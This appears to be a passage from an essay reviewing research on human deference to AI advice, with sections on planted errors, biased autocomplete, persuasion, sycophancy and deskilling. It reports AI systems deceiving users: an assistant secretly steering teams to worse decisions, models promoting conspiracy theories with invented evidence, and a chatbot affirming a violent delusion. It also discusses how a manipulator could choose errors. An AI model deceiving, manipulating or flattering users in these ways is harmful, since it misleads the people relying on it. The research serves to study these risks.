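Even with the bonus and feedback, people did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. They answered correctly 45.5% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 64.2% of the time when they had to answer without it. Without the bonus and feedback, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%. The gap was wider with the bonus and feedback (about 19 points, compared with 12) because they improved unaided answers more than answers given after wrong advice. These comparisons are rough, since each participant answered only one question without the assistant.

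Shaw and Nave then combined the three experiments with a small extra online sample, giving 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one question. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1%.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who enjoyed thinking hard or did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to, although neither trait clearly predicted following advice in the second experiment. Trust was the most consistent predictor, as the argument about integration would lead us to expect. But participants rated their trust after using the assistant, so that experience could have influenced their ratings.

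These experiments also don't show what happens as a person comes to depend on an assistant, because participants used it for only one session. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the results "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" rather than a complete map of everyday use.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to leave a question open when they don't know the answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used, Step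 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model the questions directly. In the other experiments, the AI groups saw wrong answers that the researchers had recorded from the model. In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

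| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: 314 people | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: 310 people | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: 812 people, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: 843 people, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
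| 4: 853 people, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They also gave fewer correct answers, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and the results were much the same as when people had to request it. People therefore don't have to ask for an AI's advice to be affected by it, which matters for the AI summaries that now appear above search results.

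Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. But in all three experiments that tested this, AI changed how often people declined by about the same amount with and without money at stake. Money made people consult the AI slightly less. In the third experiment, they consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake, compared with 5.3 without. Money also made people with AI more accurate.

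Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that. When they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, answering was worth it whenever they thought they had a better than even chance of being right. In the second experiment, those with AI and money at stake were about 74% confident on average, so it was reasonable for them to answer, though they were mistaken in thinking that the AI could answer such questions reliably.

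People without AI also answered too often. In the second experiment, those with money at stake got 33% of the questions right, declined to answer 21%, and got the other 46% wrong, so they lost money on average. With AI, people got about 81% wrong.

Admitting ignorance would protect someone from a planted claim, because she would keep looking for an answer or do without one. If the teacher admits she doesn't know which of two care agencies is better, she may ask a neighbour, but she may stop looking if the assistant names one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If the AI is usually right, however, answering more questions would often be an improvement.

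### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors can check an AI's answer against more knowledge than people taking a film quiz can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

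The doctors who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each altered case. The doctors were misled despite their training, although without an untrained group we can't tell whether the training helped. There was also no group without AI, so we know that wrong advice was worse than correct advice, but not whether it was worse than none. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

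*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to how a manipulator might work, building trust with accurate answers before giving false ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

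Some systems cite sources so that users can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, CORA, with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

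CORA improved the doctors' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 correct ones to wrong ones. But they were more likely to abandon a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

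These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign which wrong answers would seem well supported, so the errors with apparent support may have been more plausible anyway. Still, the doctors had all been checking. Their sources came from the same system that made the mistake, so checking could reassure them about a wrong answer. A manipulator who controlled both the answer and the sources could exploit this.

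The doctors in that study had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. People who ask an assistant first may be easier to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

Errors that all lean in one direction resemble manipulation more than scattered errors do. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's recommendations did not eliminate the harm.

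### Whether deferring to the AI is rational

Much of what looks like cognitive surrender may be reasonable. If an adviser is usually right, a person who follows it will sometimes be wrong but will make fewer mistakes overall. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy.

People also underuse good advice in many settings. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would make them more accurate. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Medical Economics reports that people distrusted and overrode algorithms in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, and that when AI alone outperformed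 humans, having a person double-check its work made the results worse. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the University of Pavia reached a similar conclusion about advice in general.

Suppose an AI answers 95 questions in 100 correctly, and a person working alone answers 70 correctly. If she always defers to the AI, she cuts her errors from 30 to 5. Working out her own answer first doesn't help much if she can then only choose between it and the AI's. If their errors are independent, the AI is right at least 85% of the time when they disagree. If she kept her own answer in every disagreement, she would be back to 30 errors. To do better than the AI, she needs further evidence about which of its answers are wrong.

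This is a strong case for deferring to an honest AI, but it assumes that the five errors are random. Someone who controls the AI could choose which five answers are wrong.

Suppose a mistake costs her $10 on each of 95 minor questions and $2,000 on each of the other five, which concern her savings. Her chance of error is the same for every question.

| Policy | Expected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
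| She decides everything alone | 30 | $3,285 |
| She defers, and the AI's errors are random | 5 | about $550 |
| She defers, and someone else picks the five errors | 5 | $10,000 |

The AI is 95% accurate in each of the last two rows, but deferring to it is much better than working alone in one and leads to three times the loss in the other. Testing the AI's average accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because she would expect to find one error in 20 randomly chosen answers in either. To tell them apart, she would have to look at which questions the AI got wrong and who gained from the mistakes.

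It doesn't follow that she should stop deferring. Let *q* be the chance that someone has planted a false answer to an important question. Assume that the AI is certainly wrong if so, and wrong 5% of the time otherwise. Its chance of being wrong is then

*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

This is smaller than her own 30% chance of error as long as *q* is below 0.25/0.95, or about 26%. If her only alternative is her own judgement, she should keep deferring unless tampering is quite likely. If she can instead ask a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 5%.

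The rational deference objection therefore shows that not every uncritical use of AI is a mistake, but it is much less reassuring about manipulation. A person can be right to defer to an AI and still be exposed to manipulation, just as she can be right to hire an accountant who could rob her. The chance of tampering also depends on the question, and is presumably tiny for the boiling point of ethanol but larger for which care agency to choose, because somebody profits from that answer. She can learn little about an AI's reliability on questions like the second from a record of accuracy based mostly on questions nobody wanted to influence.

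The argument becomes more pressing as AI improves. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered most of their film questions correctly. Users of a better model have stronger reasons to defer to it and see fewer mistakes that might teach them to doubt it. If someone then tampers with the model, its users will have had little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

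### From mistakes to manipulation

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose or planted the wrong answers, so in one sense they were already testing manipulation. A person who accepts an answer without checking it will accept it whether the error is accidental or deliberate. People's willingness to follow mistakes should therefore be some guide to how they would respond to a manipulator.

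It could be an underestimate. The assistants were wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's test and almost always in the film quiz, far more often than a careful manipulator would allow. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious. A manipulator could also choose falsehoods that are hard to catch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. A manipulator who only wanted someone to be wrong about something could copy the mistakes people already accept most readily, and would do at least as well as if he chose mistakes at random.

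But manipulators usually want people to believe or do something specific, which the target may have reason to resist. Few participants would have cared what colour a cartoon turtle was, but the teacher cares a great deal whether she has an operation, and she might wonder why an answer pushed her towards one. Participants also had little reason to suspect that anyone would profit from misleading them. People watch for bad motives as well as incompetence, as Sperber and his colleagues argue, so they may resist a self-interested lie better than an innocent mistake. The experiments could then overstate how easily a manipulator would succeed.

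An AI may also be able to adapt to people's suspicions. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant learned to predict how each team's trust in it would change and used those predictions to steer the team towards worse decisions.

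## Letting an AI form or shape one's beliefs

The wrong answers in those experiments were mostly about puzzles, film details and written cases, which people could forget once the session ended. But an opinion about a public policy, or about which newspapers to trust, can affect what a person thinks for years.

### When someone has offloaded a belief

Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for relying on something outside oneself to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions for an exchange with an AI to count:

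- **Uptake:** the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI told her or how it framed the question.
- **Commitment:** she reasons from the belief and acts on it.
- **Persistence:** her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's answer, including in other situations.

They intend the uptake condition to exclude looking up facts and accepting ordinary testimony. Someone who looks up a fact only retrieves information, whereas someone who offloads a belief depends on the AI's own synthesis or recommendation. In ordinary testimony, one person passes on a belief to another, but an AI, they argue, generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have come up with alone.

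In Guingrich and colleagues' main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery store to use, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. She keeps shopping there until she and other people come to see her as part of a posh set that she never chose to join. Had she thought about what mattered to her, she would have picked ALDI, which is cheaper. They contrast her with a user who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and quality. The chatbot tells him that Waitrose is closest but that ALDI is cheaper and only slightly further away, and he goes to ALDI. They count this as ordinary cognitive offloading because he made the decision himself.

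Yet this second shopper also seems to meet all three conditions. He believes ALDI is cheaper because the chatbot told him so, acts on that belief, and will presumably still hold it next month. If someone had paid to have the prices reversed, he would have gone to the more expensive shop just as confidently. A price guides action and reasoning, which is how Guingrich and colleagues describe "belief-laden" content, even though they could answer that a price is only basic information.

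The line between an AI and a human adviser is no clearer. A doctor who recommends a drug has also weighed evidence and framed the choice in ways her patient couldn't have alone. If he believes her, takes the drug and continues to believe her, he has met the same conditions, yet nothing has gone wrong.

The conditions are also too loose because they leave out why the person agreed. If the retired teacher reads an argument from her assistant, checks the evidence and changes her mind permanently, she meets all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues get closer to what matters by distinguishing offloading from delegation. Someone who asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides for herself has delegated the research. She has offloaded a belief if she accepts it mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps it because the AI continues to affirm it.

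One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the AI reversed its answer without giving a reason. The teacher would want to know what had changed if she prefers a care agency because its carers arrive on time. But if she prefers it only because the assistant recommended it, she would probably change her mind too, and whoever controls the assistant could change it again.

Persistence, however, may be too much to ask. Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions but later allow that the first two may be enough. The weaker version seems right for manipulation, since a false belief that lasts only an afternoon could still lead the teacher to sign a consent form.

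An offloaded belief can also lead to others. If someone takes an AI's word for which news sources are reliable and then believes whatever those sources publish, a single planted answer can shape many of their opinions. Guingrich and colleagues also include unintentional offloading, where rankings, defaults or wording steer a person who doesn't notice and may not have asked for an opinion. Researchers have tested this with software that suggests the next words of a sentence.

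### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set it up so that some people saw suggestions that mostly praised social media and others saw suggestions that mostly criticised it.

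People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in any given sentence. Haste explained part of this effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The assistant also shifted people's opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift in opinion was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which is small for an individual.

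Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. The researchers had to infer who agreed because they asked about earlier views only after the task. Disagreement made people more watchful, as Sperber and his colleagues would expect, but more than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

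*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several members of the same team. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect.

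About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that seeing a suggestion can be enough to shift someone's opinion. But these people chose to ignore the assistant, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, and random assignment doesn't rule out those differences in this comparison.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, people who had AI help moved towards the assistant's side, while those who wrote alone didn't. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three-quarters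 of those who had AI help described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The failure of the warnings is surprising, because warnings did help in the experiments on tampered files. This may be because forged words are easier to check, since each word either was or wasn't on the list. A biased suggestion may be true, and it may influence writers by bringing some considerations to mind and not others, so a warned writer has nothing definite to reject.

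Williams-Ceci's team can't say exactly how the suggestions changed opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The team measured opinions only in the short term, so it is also unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

The comparison with the list is the most useful result for the argument about integration. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's arguments either as suggestions while they wrote or in a separate list, and the arguments had more influence as suggestions. This is some evidence that building a tool into a task makes its user easier to influence. However, repetition could explain part of the difference, since the suggestions kept appearing as people typed and the list appeared only once.

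### Chatbots that argue a case

Chatbots can also be used to persuade people openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

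The models persuaded people mostly with information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, because telling another model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

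This kind of persuasion isn't limited to large companies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 to about 9 points, at least as much as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved.

Second, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points on average. This is mildly reassuring about assistants that have information about their users. But the models were given, at most, a person's opinion, her reasons for it and nine details such as age and party. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year could have much more.

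Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that chatbots might surpass even elite human persuaders because they can produce relevant information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that chatbots now do so in written conversation.

### Arguing for what is false

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with AI changed people's support for presidential candidates. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and tests whether AI is as persuasive when its conclusion is false as when it is true. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how confident they were that it was true, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories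 were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

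Except in the third row, the models were allowed to invent evidence. Under that condition, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 alongside the last three models in the table. It mostly argued against the theories instead of promoting them as instructed, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

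Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

Participants didn't think less of a model for misleading them. In the first study, people who heard the model argue for the theory rated its arguments as stronger than people who heard it argue against the theory did (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Trust is part of integration, so manipulating people through an assistant might leave them more attached to it.

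Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as told, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still somewhat persuasive. True statements can mislead if someone picks the suggestive ones and leaves out the context, as in the assistant's comparison of the two care agencies. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 in the third. A user who checked the claims in those conversations one by one would have found most of them true.

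When the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants after the conversation that it might have deceived them, and a second chatbot went through the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So the false beliefs were easy to correct when the correction came within minutes and the researchers admitted the deception, but a real victim of manipulation would seldom get either.

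The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and to say how likely they were to share it. Willingness to share did not always change with belief. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for one, it rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In Guingrich and colleagues' terms, people took up the belief without committing to it strongly. They may have felt less sure than their ratings suggested, or worried about looking foolish.

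Even a short verdict from an AI can mislead people, and adding a false explanation misleads them more. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. About half of them rated news headlines. When the AI called a false headline true without explaining why, belief in it rose by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.3. When the AI called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 1.7 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.7. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

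Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. Part of this difference may come from where the ratings started. If a person already doubts a false headline, her rating can change only a little when the AI's explanation supports her view, but it can change a lot when the explanation contradicts it.

For false headlines, explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't logically support the verdict, so people were evidently paying some attention to the reasoning. But those who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

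### When the assistant simply agrees

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them because they like it, can also strengthen a false belief that nobody planted. The teacher's assistant was sycophantic when it called her muddled letter superb.

People usually say an AI "hallucinates" when it produces something false. The philosopher Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that people who rely on AI to remember, plan and make sense of their lives can come to hallucinate *with* it. This can start with the AI's mistake. She imagines Otto using a chatbot as his memory. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and perhaps shows him a generated picture of himself there. Otto might then seem to remember a visit he never made.

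It can also start with the user's mistake, as in a real case Osler discusses. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had talked about his plans with Sarai, a chatbot "girlfriend" on the app Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. When he told the chatbot what he intended, it replied, "That's very wise," and told him he was well trained. A mental health assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis.

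Osler thinks the chatbot was both a tool Chail used to work out and record his plan and a companion whose approval made the plan seem real. People often rely on each other to find out what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise, for example, may ask her partner whether he hears it too. A friend would probably have reacted to Chail's plan with alarm, or at least with questions. A chatbot that agrees with whatever it is told feels like a second opinion but provides no independent check.

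This account explains how a chatbot could sustain a delusion, but we can't determine from one case how much difference the chatbot made. Chail was seriously ill and might have gone to Windsor without it. We also can't infer from his case how often something similar happens to people who are well.

Chail's case reveals a gap in the three conditions for belief offloading. His delusion originated with him, so it fails the uptake condition. But Guingrich and colleagues' general definition includes relying on something else to *keep* a belief, which is roughly what Osler thinks Chail did.

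This can happen without anyone intending it, but a manipulator could exploit it by having the assistant agree with something the user already half believes. Costello's participants had all chosen theories they found partly credible, and they rated the model as more collaborative when it supported their theory.

### Evidence that people resist

Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2026 that people discounted an AI that disagreed with them. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* points to a similar but weaker reluctance. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw the answer of an AI biased towards one of the two. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 33% of the time. Even so, their own judgements became more biased after they had worked with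 it, so a person can give an AI's judgement less weight than her own and still drift towards it over hundreds of decisions.

If disagreement puts people on guard, firm opinions will be hard for an assistant to reverse. Consistent with this, Jakesch's participants were quicker to notice a slant that went against their own views. This gives the teacher's decision about her operation some protection, but she is less protected on questions where she has no view yet or where the assistant tells her what she would like to hear.

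AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o about a dubious belief they held. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6. Telling people they were talking to an "expert" rather than an AI made no measurable difference. Boissin concludes that people changed their minds because of the arguments, not because of any special trust in machines. The comparison was a little weak, because only 45% of the people in the "expert" group described the speaker as human.

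This seems to support Mercier's view that people respond sensibly to good arguments, and it suggests that much AI persuasion is rational persuasion and not manipulation. But Costello's models were about as persuasive with invented evidence. Together with Danry's finding about illogical explanations, this suggests that people's vigilance protects them much better against bad reasoning than against false facts, because they can judge whether a reason supports a conclusion but can't easily judge, during a conversation, whether the reason is true.

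Conditions outside the laboratory may also limit these effects. Hackenburg's participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to keep up such demanding conversations. Word suggestions don't require that patience, because they appear while people are already writing for other reasons.

### Frequent users and trusting users

Of these researchers, Costello and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent users most directly. They combined their four studies, leaving out conversations in which the model had not followed its instructions, and looked for the kinds of people whose beliefs AI changed most. They measured the swing, the average difference in belief change between similar people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it. In the first study, for example, the average swing was about 26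 points (13.6 up and 12.1 down).

Attitudes to AI predicted the swing better than any other personal characteristic. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation higher in trust in AI, but 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation higher in how often people used AI.

This complicates the claim that integration makes people easier to manipulate, because integration includes both habit and trust, which here have opposite associations with susceptibility. If the two associations simply add up, a person one standard deviation above average on both would have a swing only about 1 point larger than average. A heavy user with average trust would be less susceptible than most people, and a light user with high trust in AI would be more susceptible.

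The result about trust is closer to what the argument predicts. It is also stronger evidence than the link between trust and cognitive surrender, because Costello and colleagues measured trust before the conversation rather than after it. But the swing adds together how far a person would follow a lying AI and how far she would follow an honest one, so a large swing isn't the same as gullibility. The measure can't rule out that trusting people benefited more from the corrections as well as being harmed more by the falsehoods.

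Danry and colleagues found a similar pattern with false verdicts. People who trusted AI more were more likely to believe false headlines that it labelled true and doubt true ones that it labelled false. Trust made no further difference to the effect of explanations. But Danry and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, asked about trust only after the task.

Neither study assigned people to use AI more or to trust it more, so neither can show that use or trust caused the difference. Participants also had no history with the chatbot. Costello's question was about trust in "AI technologies like ChatGPT", and the answer may be a poor guide to how much someone trusts a particular assistant that has handled her letters, medicines and appointments for two years.

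## Whether relying on AI weakens the ability to judge for oneself

Two years of relying on an assistant for letters, medicines and appointments might change the teacher's abilities as well as her trust in it. People who worry about this often treat three separate claims as one: that people think less while they use AI, that they lose skills they no longer practise, and that those skills include the ones that protect them from manipulation. Only the third bears directly on how easily others can manipulate the teacher. She could forget how to set out a formal letter and still quickly notice when someone is trying to sell her something.

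Even that loss would matter less to people who rarely check, because checking gives them little protection to begin with. The light user of AI described earlier checks four items in ten, and the heavy user checks one in ten. If checks went from exposing half of planted items to exposing only 40%, the light user would accept 84% of planted items instead of 80%, and the heavy user 96% instead of 95%.

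### Effort while the AI is in use

People seem to put less effort into a task when AI helps them. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned people to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it scored lower on a questionnaire about mental effort, attention and depth of thought. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey in which office workers who often used generative AI also reported less effort and said they had moved from "doing" to "overseeing". Both studies rely on self-reports, and overseeing a task well also takes thought.

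In a study reported in 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for a physical sign of reduced effort by recording the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures this activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the people using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were less closely related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without help, and Kosmyna's team called the result "cognitive debt".

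Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the EEG methods, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of detail that would make the analysis hard to reproduce. The recordings are also weak evidence of harm because offloading is meant to make the brain work less hard, and a person adding numbers on a calculator would presumably show something similar. The lingering effects are more relevant to lost skill, but they come from the same small study.

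### Whether experienced people lose a skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that points out possible growths. The AI switched on automatically on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was installed and 22.4% during the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

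The centres did not introduce AI at random, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

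The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before they started using it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If AI improves detection, as most randomised trials have found, something else may have been lowering it on all days. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

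*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

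Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during it, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

### Whether AI stops people learning

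Most experiments study skills that people are still learning. In a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the basic version of the AI raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. Another version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, largely avoided the harm.

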